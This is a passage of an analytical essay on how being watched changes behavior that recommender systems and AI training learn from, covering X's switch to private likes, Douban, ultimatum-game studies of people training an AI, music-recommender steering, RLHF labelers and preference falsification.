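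A person who sees a post is unlikely to like it, so the logarithm of the change in likes approximates the audience term, as it did for police use of force. Comparing risky posts with safer ones puts the extra audience term for a risky like between about −0.04 and 0.02.

### An equivalence test that doesn't establish equivalence

A non-significant result may only mean that the data were too noisy. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Here they chose 1% in either direction, reported that every weekly estimate fell within those bounds, and concluded that the true effect was null.

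That conclusion goes too far. To establish equivalence, the whole confidence interval has to fit inside the bounds, not just the estimate. The intervals for the full four weeks already extend past 1%, and a single week contains less data. The reported p-values for the test are all above 0.05, but a standard equivalence test needs them to be below it.

The comparison with reposts has the narrowest interval, but it is probably less precise than it looks. In two of the weeks before the change, likes had already moved by more than 4% relative to reposts, with no new policy to explain it. The researchers reran the analysis to allow for such drift and still found no significant effect, but this adjustment widens the intervals, which makes a null result more likely. The data are good evidence against a change of 10%, but not against one of 2 or 3%.

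### What 203 users said they would do

The researchers also asked 203 active X users in the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private.

| Topic | Average rise when private |
|---|---|
| Immigration and border security | 5.1 points |
| Abortion | 4.8 |
| Corruption in government | 4.3 |
| Transgender rights | 3.9 |
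| Gun control | 3.5 |
| Black Lives Matter | 3.3 |
| Pop culture | 3.7 |
| Art | 1.2 |
| Charities working to end hunger | −0.4 |

The rises for art and for charities could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The rise for pop culture was as large as the one for gun control, even though pop culture was supposed to be a safe topic. Perhaps some people are embarrassed by the celebrities they follow.

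When the researchers asked about types of account instead of topics, the rating for an account that posts adult content rose from 13 to 23, by far the largest increase for any topic or account type. X's own data would be a poor check on this, because the company had just changed its rules to permit adult content, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk announces that Likes are now private for all X users* points out.

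The researchers mistakenly conclude from the overlapping confidence intervals for the public and private ratings that these changes within individuals were too small to shift the group's average. Every participant gave both ratings, so the average individual change equals the change in the group's average. For abortion, the group's average rose from 35.5 to 40.3, which is the 4.8-point change in the table.

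They then explain the contrast with the platform data as a gap between what people intend and what they do. People often fail to act on their intentions, and participants who rate the same topic twice can guess what the survey is about. But the contrast may be smaller than it appears. If we read the ratings as probabilities, privacy would raise likes on the risky topics by about 8% relative to the safe ones. Only about half of the participants had known about the change before the survey told them. If the other half carried on as before, the increase would shrink to about 4%, which is just inside the interval for the comparison with safer posts but still well outside the interval for the comparison with reposts.

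The researchers doubt that the null result arose because users didn't know likes had become private, partly because survey participants who already knew gave similar answers to the rest. That comparison is weak evidence of how people behaved on X, since the survey described public and private likes to everyone. The researchers' check four months later is more useful, but only if users had learned of the change by then.

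If users don't notice a policy, *w* stays at 1. For some users *w* may already have been 0 before the change, because paying subscribers had been able to hide their likes since September 2023. 9to5Mac reports that X later emailed users to say that some likes might have remained publicly visible after the change, which gave users a reason to be less trusting from then on.

### Authors, supporters and unchanged totals

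*You Can No Longer See Users' 'Likes' on X* (Lee, 2024) reports that the banner on users' own lists of likes read "Your likes are private. Only you can see them." However, authors could still see who had liked their posts. For likes between friends, the author may be the audience that matters most, since a like can be a greeting or a returned favor. The change hid likes from followers, employers and strangers, but it left that motive in place.

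Those other viewers can also discourage some likes and encourage others. One reader may avoid liking a post about abortion because a colleague might see it, while another likes it so that fellow campaigners will. Suppose such a post used to get 2,000 likes. Once likes are private, 200 shy readers start liking these posts, and 200 who had liked them for show stop. The total is still 2,000, but the records of 400 people have changed. X's ranking system works from each user's own history, so before the change it would have underestimated the first group's interest in these posts and overestimated the second's. Among Braghieri's students, too, a small average shift came with a much larger loss of information.

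The new policy also stopped likes from spreading posts. Before June 2024, a user's likes could put posts into their followers' feeds. If risky posts had relied on this more than others, they would have lost viewers just as their remaining viewers became freer to like them. The comparison with reposts partly corrects for this, because a post that loses viewers also loses reposts. But the policy may have changed reposting too, since people who wanted others to see their support could no longer show it with a like and might have reposted instead.

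### When Douban began to show names

Seeing whether individuals changed requires following them, and an opposite change on Douban, a Chinese online community with discussion groups, made that possible. On July 16, 2018, Douban began to show the usernames of people who liked an article. Previously it had shown only the number of likes. Douban revealed names on old articles as well as new ones, so Qian, Koh and Zhang could also see who had given the earlier likes. *From Anonymity to Accountability* followed 911,791 users for 43 weeks.

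Likes per user fell by 22.3%, which corresponds to an audience term of −0.25. The fall was larger among users who had more followers or posted more, as one would expect if they were protecting an image. Most of these usernames need not have been connected to a real name. The supply of articles did not change measurably, and likes also fell relative to comments, which had always shown usernames.

People changed how often they liked articles much more than what kind of articles they liked. Swearwords made up about 0.08% of the words in a typical liked article, and the new policy lowered that share by roughly a ninth. This matters for the X result because, if hiding names had raised likes on every kind of post equally, comparing risky posts with safer ones would not have detected the rise. The comparison with reposts should have detected a general rise of 20% or more, but it showed none.

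The two platforms seem to differ, for several plausible reasons. Douban put names right under the article, where users would notice them, whereas on X a single name was usually one among thousands. People may also react faster to losing privacy than to gaining it. A user who sees their name under a crude joke can stop liking such posts at once, but someone who gave up liking political posts years ago has to learn about the new policy and then change a habit. Very active users and automated accounts also give a large share of all likes on X, and bots have no reputation to protect. The 22.3% is uncertain too, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison that depends on how well Qian and colleagues allowed for the underlying trend.

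X hid the names of people who like a post but still shows the number of likes. That number also influences users, so its effect remains in the data. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) describes an experiment on the Chinese app WeChat with more than 5.5 million showings of 82 ads. Users saw an ad with no likes, with one like, or with all the likes it had collected. A single visible like raised both likes and clicks by nearly one percentage point. Further likes led people to add their own but not to click. Huang and Lin, who ran the experiment, distinguish the pressure to conform from the information that other people's likes provide in *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (2026). A machine that learned from likes would infer that the popular ads interested people more, while one that learned from clicks would not.

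### How large an effect remains possible

The X study counts against the idea that public engagement data are mainly a performance. Suppose people had been suppressing half of the likes they wanted to give to risky posts. Privacy would have doubled those likes among users who knew about it, so even if only one user in ten knew, the total would have risen by 10%. If instead half of the existing likes had been given only to impress third parties, the total would have fallen by 5% with the same one in ten aware. Both figures lie outside the intervals for the first four weeks. Performance on that scale could have gone undetected only if the two effects nearly canceled out, or if people were performing for the post's author.

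An overall effect of up to about 4% remains possible, or about 8% among users who knew of the change, if half of all users did. That is minor for predicting totals. If 1% of the people who see a post like it, an 8% rise brings the figure to 1.08%, which would seldom change the order of a feed. But some users may have liked more posts and others fewer, and the study doesn't limit how large those opposite changes could be. They matter more to a system meant to learn what each person wants.

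X could measure them by comparing likes with clicks and the time users linger on a post, which its system also predicts and other users can't see. If a person's likes matched their clicks and lingering more closely after June 2024 than before, their public likes had left out part of what they wanted to read. Likes still appeared to be private in May 2026, according to Engadget's *X has a new private hub for users' bookmarks* (2026), so X has about two years of private likes to compare with the public ones. Users still had reason to think their private likes were observed, however, because the pop-up that announced the change told them that the feed would respond to what they liked.

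## People who know that an algorithm is learning from them

The ranking system on X still learns from likes, though other users can no longer see them. People have no image to protect in front of the system, because it doesn't admire or disapprove of anyone. But it acts on what it learns, so anyone who knows this has a reason to behave in whatever way gets them the result they want.

### Turning down money to train an AI

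In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) analyzed the choices of 213 people who each responded to 24 offers to split $10. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 and came from an AI on half the rounds and another participant on the rest. About half of the responders, chosen at random, read beforehand that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. On every round, their screen also showed a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer was training an AI. They rejected more unfair offers, meaning $3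 or less, than a control group that read nothing about training. Whether the offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

Both groups knew that they were taking part in a study, so the comparison measures the added effect of a learning algorithm on people who already had researchers as an audience. The Washington police trial similarly measured the added effect of a camera when other observers were already present.

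Even a selfish person had a reason to reject unfair offers in this experiment. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. The later session would pay 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer one dollar more would earn that person another 15 cents.

Treiman and colleagues removed this incentive in a second experiment, with 335 people. One group trained an AI that they would face themselves, another trained an AI that only other participants would face, and a control group didn't train an AI. Both training groups rejected unfair offers at about the same rate, and more often than the control group. They also seem to have rejected more offers of $4, which hadn't happened in the first experiment.

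The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In Treiman and colleagues' logistic model, training an AI lowered the log-odds of accepting an offer by 0.37 in the first experiment, which was not statistically significant by itself. In the second, it lowered them by 1.69 among people who had received the same instructions. The effect was weaker for higher offers in both experiments.

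The stakes were also tiny. Turning down $3 meant losing 15 cents if that round was the one that counted, or about six tenths of a cent on average. An algorithm that treated the amounts on the screen as real payoffs would infer that these people would rather lose $3 than accept an unfair split, and would overstate their average loss by a factor of 480. Treiman and colleagues note that people in other studies accepted unfair offers more often when more money was at stake, and that their results may not carry over to other games.

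Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five experiments with the same game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People again changed their behavior to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from it. Participants could then play again, knowing that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI still behaved differently from those who hadn't, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit.

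Staff in the hospitals went back to their usual hand hygiene within about an hour of the auditor leaving. If training an AI changes people's behavior for longer than that, records made afterwards are a poor baseline for unwatched behavior, as were the police shifts without cameras.

Later experiments reversed the AI's role. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make in a later session. Participants who wanted the most money should now have accepted every offer, which would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept stingy proposals later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation.

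This result is hard to explain as an investment, but it doesn't show that people acted without thinking. Someone could decide after careful thought that a machine should refuse unfair splits. And a person who planned to propose even splits in the later session would lose nothing if the AI rejected uneven ones.

### A display, a wish about machines, or a new preference

The extra rejections could mean that people displayed a norm of fairness because they felt watched. They may instead have been as willing as ever to take $2 themselves but wanted machines to make fair offers. Or the experience may have changed how much they cared about fairness. The explanation matters for what a machine should learn from the rejections, especially to anyone who thinks that people's wishes for machines should count for more than their own conduct.

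The picture of a webcam makes it more plausible that participants were displaying norms. No camera was filming them, but the picture might have made them feel watched, as pictures of eyes may do. Only the groups training an AI saw it, so the 2023 experiments can't separate its effect from that of the training.

A wish for AI to treat others fairly would explain why people gave up money to train one that only strangers would meet. They may also have hoped that strangers were doing the same for them. In another version of the experiment, participants read that nobody in the study would meet the AI, and the results were very similar, according to TRIADS, a data science institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work. That counts against an exchange of favors. It also fits poorly with the wish for fairness, since an AI that nobody meets can't treat anyone unfairly. Perhaps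 participants assumed that the researchers would use the AI elsewhere.

The instructions didn't explain how the AI would learn, so participants also had to guess what their rejections would teach it. An AI designed to earn as much as possible would learn from a rejected $2 to offer slightly more next time. One designed to keep participants' earnings low might learn to offer less, since a rejection leaves them with nothing.

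According to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask participants why they acted as they did. Kool suggested that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment might have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, it isn't clear which group acted on its private tradeoff. The control group may have suppressed its dislike of unfair offers to earn a few cents, while the others gave in to it.

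People sometimes teach machines to behave badly. In 2016 Twitter users deliberately trained Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. A naive learner would have inferred that these users wanted to hear such remarks in general, though many may only have wanted to see whether they could make a company's chatbot say them.

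A better experiment would separately vary the factors that these studies combined. Everyone would first play some rounds in private to establish a baseline. The researchers would then send one group's choices to another person but not to an AI. A second group would train an AI that strangers would later meet, and a third would train an AI that the researchers promised to delete that evening. A fourth group would fill in a form that set the AI's offers directly, and would know that their play did not affect the AI. No group would see a webcam. Finally, everyone would play in private again for larger sums, in both the original game and a different one.

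| What the extra rejections are | When they should appear | What should happen in the final private rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A display of fairness | When a person reads the choices, and perhaps also when any AI learns from them | They disappear |
| A wish about machines | Only when strangers will meet the AI and there is no form for instructing it | They disappear |
| A habit | In any group that started rejecting more | They persist in the same game but not in the different one |
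| A changed preference | In any group that started rejecting more | They persist in both games, even for larger sums |

The group with the form would provide the clearest test of whether people reject low offers to influence the AI. If people use the form to demand fair offers but go back to accepting $2 themselves, they had been rejecting low offers to influence the AI. If they keep rejecting $2, they have reasons beyond the AI's future behavior.

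Parts of this design already exist. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* uses an ultimatum game with a baseline phase, a learning phase and a transfer phase. In the baseline and transfer phases, every offer appears to come from a different stranger, so a change in behavior between those two phases can't be a reaction to any one proposer. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rate how socially appropriate each possible choice in an economic game would be when the decision-maker is a person or a language model. These ratings measure standards for machines separately from the raters' own conduct. But the instructions define "socially appropriate" as what most people agree is correct, so the ratings measure the norm people perceive, which may differ from what they personally want.

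### Using likes to steer a music player

People also adjust their behavior for an algorithm that learns from them when fairness isn't an issue. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people to use a music player built for the study, and analyzed data from 657 of them. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest received no such information. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences in the music can't explain differences between the groups.

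People who believed that likes mattered used the like and dislike buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who believed that listening time mattered. (Cen and colleagues' abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, slightly more than these rounded averages imply.) The group given no information averaged about 9. A naive learner given only these records would infer that people in the likes group had much stronger opinions about music.

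The participants were steering the algorithm, not displaying a norm, since no one approves or disapproves of pressing a button in a music player. In Cen and colleagues' model, a user who ignores the algorithm responds to each song in the way that is most enjoyable at that moment, while a strategic user chooses the responses that bring the most enjoyment over all the songs to come. The effect on later songs belongs in the audience term of the logistic formula, because it exists only if something is learning.

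A person who expects their choices to shape future recommendations may skip something they like or endorse something they dislike. Someone who enjoys cat videos may skip one because they expect the platform to show them nothing else afterwards. One participant reported disliking a Blink-182 song but giving it a thumbs-up to hear more punk, explaining, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". An algorithm that interpreted the thumbs-up as approval of the song, rather than as a request for more punk, would be wrong.

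The experiment also varied whether people had anything to gain. Half of the participants read that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. The others read that the study was about what music people like in general. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, apparently because they were sorting through the music to train the algorithm instead of listening to what they enjoyed.

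X could check its data by comparing likes with the time people spend on a post, but this check is weaker if people know that the ranking system can also track that time. They may hurry past a post they are curious about to avoid being shown more like it.

Participants might have done what the instructions seemed to ask for. Cen and colleagues reply that people who had read only about listening time used likes and dislikes less, although their instructions didn't mention either. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on other controls, which none of the instructions mentioned. This is a good reply, but one result fits poorly with the idea that people were steering the algorithm for their own benefit. What they read about the algorithm changed their ratings about as much whether or not they expected recommendations. Perhaps they were following habits from Spotify, or wanted to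 help the researchers learn what they liked. In either case, how often they pressed the like and dislike buttons depended on what they believed about the algorithm.

In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described steering algorithms in their own lives. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them, so the figure is rough. Participants' tactics included private browsing, keeping separate accounts for different moods, and leaving the room while an unwanted video played, to confuse the system.

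Some people also try to influence what others see. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 of 100 users had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to affect other people's feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who followed and shared certain creators to resist what they saw as the suppression of marginalized groups. A like given for this reason resembles a vote on what the platform should promote, and it could come from someone with little interest in watching the video.

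Recommenders can also treat a temporary change in behavior as a lasting preference when users aren't trying to steer them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. The new mix outlasted the campaign and made the platform more engaging, which was not the campaign's purpose. Later records from these users would therefore reflect both what the recommender had learned and what the users originally wanted.

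### Showing a task instead of just doing it

An audience can also make behavior more informative. *Showing versus Doing*, which Mark Ho and colleagues first published in 2016, uses the example of cooking chicken to introduce the difference between teaching a task and merely performing it. Someone making dinner just washes their hands after touching the raw meat, but someone teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees them do it. This makes it easier to learn that raw chicken is dangerous. A nurse's conspicuous hand washing in front of an auditor looks much the same, but makes it harder to tell how much the nurse values clean hands in private.

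In one of the paper's two experiments, 60 people moved through a grid of colored tiles toward a goal worth points. Each of three colors could be safe or dangerous, and participants lost 2 points whenever they stepped on a dangerous tile. They knew which colors were safe. Some earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points of a second person, who would watch the route and then cross a different grid.

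People who were only doing the task took an efficient route, while those showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colors, and some walked back and forth over them. On average, the people showing the task revisited 1.38 squares a round, compared with 0.10 for the others. These detours didn't reduce the points they won on their own routes, because safe squares carried no penalty.

Mark Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task. It learned which colors were safe more accurately from the people who were trying to show this. In this case, the audience effect improved the program's learning even though its model didn't account for it.

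The reason is that a good teacher chooses examples that rule out the alternatives. The numbers 2, 2 and 2 are all even, but a student who saw only these might think that "even" means "equal to 2". The numbers 2, 18 and 202 teach the idea better. The model in the paper makes this exact:

probability of showing a route ∝ (probability that an observer infers the true rewards from it)^α

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and α measures how hard the person is trying to teach. When α is zero, the person chooses routes at random, and as α grows, they settle on the most informative one. The observer in the formula assumes that the person is just doing the task, so the person chooses routes to teach a naive learner.

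Another 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains why we should expect people to teach. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore does better if it learns what the person wants, and the person does better by helping it learn.

In the paper's example, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that interprets choices as if people were acting alone would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the same robot infers that the person likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making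 one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

With this robot, anyone who values paperclips at between about 0.45 and 0.55 should make one of each. A learner that sees only what they make can't tell these people apart, just as it couldn't tell apart the donors who all gave $10 at the door. But almost everyone in this range is better off with 50 of each, so the robot doesn't need to tell them apart unless it has a different choice to make. If it could make 99 of one kind or 50 of each, it would need to know which kind the person slightly prefers.

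Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if alone is not always the best way to teach a robot, and they warned that designers should expect experienced users to act differently. In a simulated navigation task with 500 sets of rewards, the robot made better estimates and later behaved better when it learned from routes chosen to be instructive than from routes chosen to earn the most immediately. The simulated teachers knew how the robot learned, which users of real systems usually have to guess.

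### Which mistake about teaching costs more

If people sometimes teach a learning algorithm and sometimes simply do the task, the algorithm may mistake one for the other. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) called people who teach "pedagogic" and those who just do the task "literal". They asked whether mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one does more damage than the reverse.

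In one example, a robot watches someone walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts undecided and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it becomes two-thirds sure the grass is forbidden, because the person might have taken the pavement by chance. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. The table gives the robot's average squared error, which is 0 if it is always certain of the truth and 1 if it is always certain of the opposite.

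| The person is | The robot assumes the person is | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0.25 |

A robot that doesn't recognize when someone is teaching it draws too cautious a conclusion from seeing them on the pavement, though still one in the right direction. The opposite mistake can make the robot certain of something false, because it assumes that an accidental action was meant to teach it something.

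Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game in which the person and the robot want the same result, apart from possible ties. The proof takes one step for each pair of neighboring rows in the table:

- If the person is teaching, a robot that assumes so does at least as well as one that doesn't, because it makes the best possible use of what a teacher does.
- If the robot assumes a literal person, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person, because a teacher by definition adapts to that robot and does no worse.
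- If the person is literal, a robot that assumes so does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it makes the best possible use of what a literal person does.

They also tested the result on the colored-tile routes from *Showing versus Doing*, where the robot had to identify the true set of rewards from eight possibilities. As the proof predicts, it did significantly worse when it treated people who were just doing the task as teachers than when it treated teachers as just doing the task. Treating people as teachers didn't help even when they were trying to teach. A robot that treated everyone as just doing the task did slightly better with them, though the difference could be due to chance.

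The model of teaching failed even though it predicted people's routes fairly well. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that people differ in how much they teach, which may help explain the failure. These differences hurt a robot that expects teaching more than they hurt one that doesn't. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. Milli and Dragan also show that improving a model's predictions of behavior can make the robot's conclusions about rewards worse. This goes further than the problem in the office kitchen, where the naive learner predicted well but inferred badly.

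The proof in favor of a robot that takes behavior literally applies only when the person wants the robot to learn the truth. A Meta employee who feared losing their job to an agent might have wanted the opposite, and a nurse being audited wants to look conscientious, whether or not they are. With these people, taking behavior literally can be the worse mistake.

### People whose job is to teach a model

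The demonstrations in these early papers took place in small grids, with a few dozen real participants or with simulated ones. Later research has turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI systems, in which people compare examples of a system's behavior and training rewards the kind they prefer. These people, often called labelers or annotators, know that a system will learn from their answers. Researchers can't compare those answers with records of people doing the same task unobserved, because nobody spends hours comparing a chatbot's replies except to train a system.

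Labelers' answers can depend on what they expect the system to become capable of. Suppose a labeler watches one clip of a robot carrying soup down a narrow staircase and another of it taking the long way around. The staircase is faster, but the labeler might prefer the long way because they expect the trained robot to be clumsy. A naive learner would infer that they like long routes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies how such beliefs should affect people's preferences. In earlier models, people judge what happened in each clip, or compare each action with what an ideal agent would do. The paper instead shows that, under one of these models, labelers should ideally judge against something close to the best behavior that training can produce.

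Another approach is to get people to choose in the way the learner assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests screens and training designed to do this without changing what people value. In one test, the screen gave people the information they needed to apply the assumed model. This was only a proof of concept, because producing that information requires knowing the rewards that the learner is supposed to discover. In another, the researchers trained people to follow a particular model when comparing clips. This is close to Milli and Dragan's suggestion to help people become better teachers. It could work for paid labelers, but it can't correct existing records.

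Labelers may also have goals of their own. Suppose two people rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Someone who wants a 6 and expects the other person to say 4 can get a 6 by answering 8. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labelers who misreport their preferences in this way to influence the final model, and proposes a training method that is less vulnerable to such misreporting. The method doesn't rely on paying people to be honest, which the paper describes as impractical in many real applications.

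All of these approaches assume that labelers have a preference to report, exaggerate or hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't, especially on questions of value. People may answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency pushed the results in a particular direction as well as adding random noise. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An audience term can't correct answers like these, because there may be no private view to recover.

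## Whether displayed norms are a better guide than private choices

Even when people have a settled private view, it may not be what a machine should learn. Someone who drops litter only on empty streets probably knows it is wrong, and few people would want a household robot that littered whenever nobody was around. Yet a learner that fully corrected for the effect of an audience would infer that this person doesn't mind litter. Patients likewise have good reason to prefer the hand hygiene that nurses practice when an auditor is watching. But audiences can also sustain a norm that hardly anyone believes in.

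### Conduct that people can defend

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, explains why private choices deserve more weight in some matters than in others. A shopper's options differ mainly in how they affect the shopper, so other people have little reason to object to the choice. Political choices also affect other people, who may reasonably object to a choice based on spite. Scrubbing a shared microwave is more like a political choice, as are many other acts that people judge each other for.

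Elster then sets out an argument for public debate associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In a debate about the common good, nobody can argue for a plan just because it benefits them, so even selfish speakers have to appeal to the common good. If they do this for long enough, they may come to hold the preferences they were faking at first.

Arguing in public may lead to fairer outcomes even if speakers never come to believe what they say. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French translation of a 1995 essay, Elster (2005) argues that powerful groups look for a principle that serves their interests, but that the most effective one also takes some account of weaker groups. Elster calls this the civilizing force of hypocrisy. At the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution behind closed doors, delegates from southern states made little attempt to defend slavery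 as moral and instead threatened to leave the Union. Elster thinks they might have had to be more restrained in public.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that people who must account for their conduct will keep to conduct "of which at least some decent account can be given". Mill thought accountability had this effect even when the audience had poor judgment, because people would still have to decide beforehand what they would say. If Mill was right, people have checked that they can defend their displayed conduct, but they may not have done so for their private conduct.

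The political theorist Robert Goodin defends "laundering" preferences, which means leaving some of them out of collective decisions. A person's own outlook can justify this. A smoker who keeps trying to quit craves cigarettes but also wants to be free of the craving, so counting only the craving would misrepresent what the smoker wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodin also argues that people have a latent moral sense, and that having to give reasons in public reminds them of principles they already accept. If so, part of the audience term measures something the person values but overlooks when alone, and a learner that subtracted the whole term would discard that value.

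In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's subjective preferences, which guide their everyday choices, from their ethical preferences, which they would have if they were equally likely to end up in anyone's position. Suppose playing music at midnight benefits a tenant by 2 units and harms a sleeping neighbor by 5. If the tenant gives the neighbor's loss a tenth of its full weight, the music has a net value of 1.5, so the tenant plays it. But its expected value is −1.5 for someone equally likely to be the tenant or the neighbor. A tenant who turns the music off when the neighbor knocks does what their ethical preference requires, whatever the motive.

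Whether the tenant's behavior when observed is the better guide depends on who is at the door. If the neighbor is away and the tenant turns the music off because the landlord disapproves of jazz, this doesn't help anyone sleep. A learner whose data showed only that the tenant stops playing when someone comes to the door would treat this the same as turning the music off for the neighbor.

### Norms that people enforce without believing in them

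*Sparks and prairie fires*, a 1989 paper by the economist Timur Kuran, argues that revolutions come as a surprise because people who dislike their government hide their wish for change while the opposition looks weak. The government appears unshakeable until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, and then the government's support collapses. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later paper on Eastern Europe in 1989, adds that people there misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed by hiding their views.

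Kuran calls this preference falsification, which he defines as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private one (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a New Republic review of Kuran's 1995 book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that in Kuran's theory, what people say depends on how much they want the thing itself, how their words would affect their reputation, and how much they value speaking sincerely. The first corresponds to the net value in the logistic formula and the second to the audience term. The third resembles the penalty for misstating one's view in Braghieri's model of student opinion.

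One of Kuran's examples is the Soviet Writers' Union, which voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak for *Doctor Zhivago*, although its members widely admired him and the novel. A naive learner would infer from the vote that they despised the book. As with the identical $10 gifts at the door, even an audience-aware learner couldn't tell from the vote which members actually despised it.

Powerful people can also defend almost anything in public. Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. But he also reasoned that a ruler with irresistible power could openly announce the death penalty for rebels, because the announcement would not defeat its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more principles pass the test. A police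 raid on the mafia fails it, because announcing the date would let everyone escape.

Audiences don't always make people sound less selfish. According to the encyclopedia, Nina Eliasoph found that activists talked about justice and the common good among themselves but made more self-interested arguments in public. Daniel Naurin found a similar pattern among industry lobbyists in the European Union. A learner that treated these groups' public statements as morally better than their private ones would have ranked them in the wrong order.

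Elster also objects that people may agree because they want to conform, or may adopt whichever theory of the economy makes their own gain look like the common good. Elster adds that the errors of selfish private preferences may partly cancel out, whereas people who reinforce each other's biases all err in the same direction. Averaging over many people would not remove such a shared bias. In the later essay, Elster ranks reasoned argument behind closed doors above reasoned argument in public, because public speakers commit themselves too early and try to outbid each other.

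Sunstein's main criticism of Kuran is that private preferences aren't necessarily the true ones. Social pressure shapes them too, as when a racist's views come from his family and town. Some racists are ashamed of their racism, so what they say in public may be closer to what they think is right. For Sunstein, whether preference falsification is harmful depends partly on what people feel unable to say. He sees a serious loss when people feel unable to criticize a communist government, but not when they feel unable to defend Hitler. This distinction is sensible, but a learner can't use it to choose between public and private behavior until it knows which values are good.

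### Saudi husbands who misjudged their neighbors

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) documented a norm that most people privately rejected, and tested what happened when people learned that most others rejected it too. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many of the others in their group had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. Their average guess was 63%, and 72% of them guessed too low.

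Husbands in Saudi Arabia commonly have the final say over whether their wives work. About 65% of the men said their wives had jobs, but later interviews showed that most of these women worked from home. Only about 8% of wives had jobs outside the home, where others could easily see that they worked.

A random half of the men then saw how many in their group had agreed with the statement. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would send her job listings. Three to five months later, a survey company phoned the men, and 381 of them gave usable answers.

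| Outcome | Men not shown the group's answers | Men shown the group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife currently worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
| Average guess of support among neighbors | 44% | 57% |

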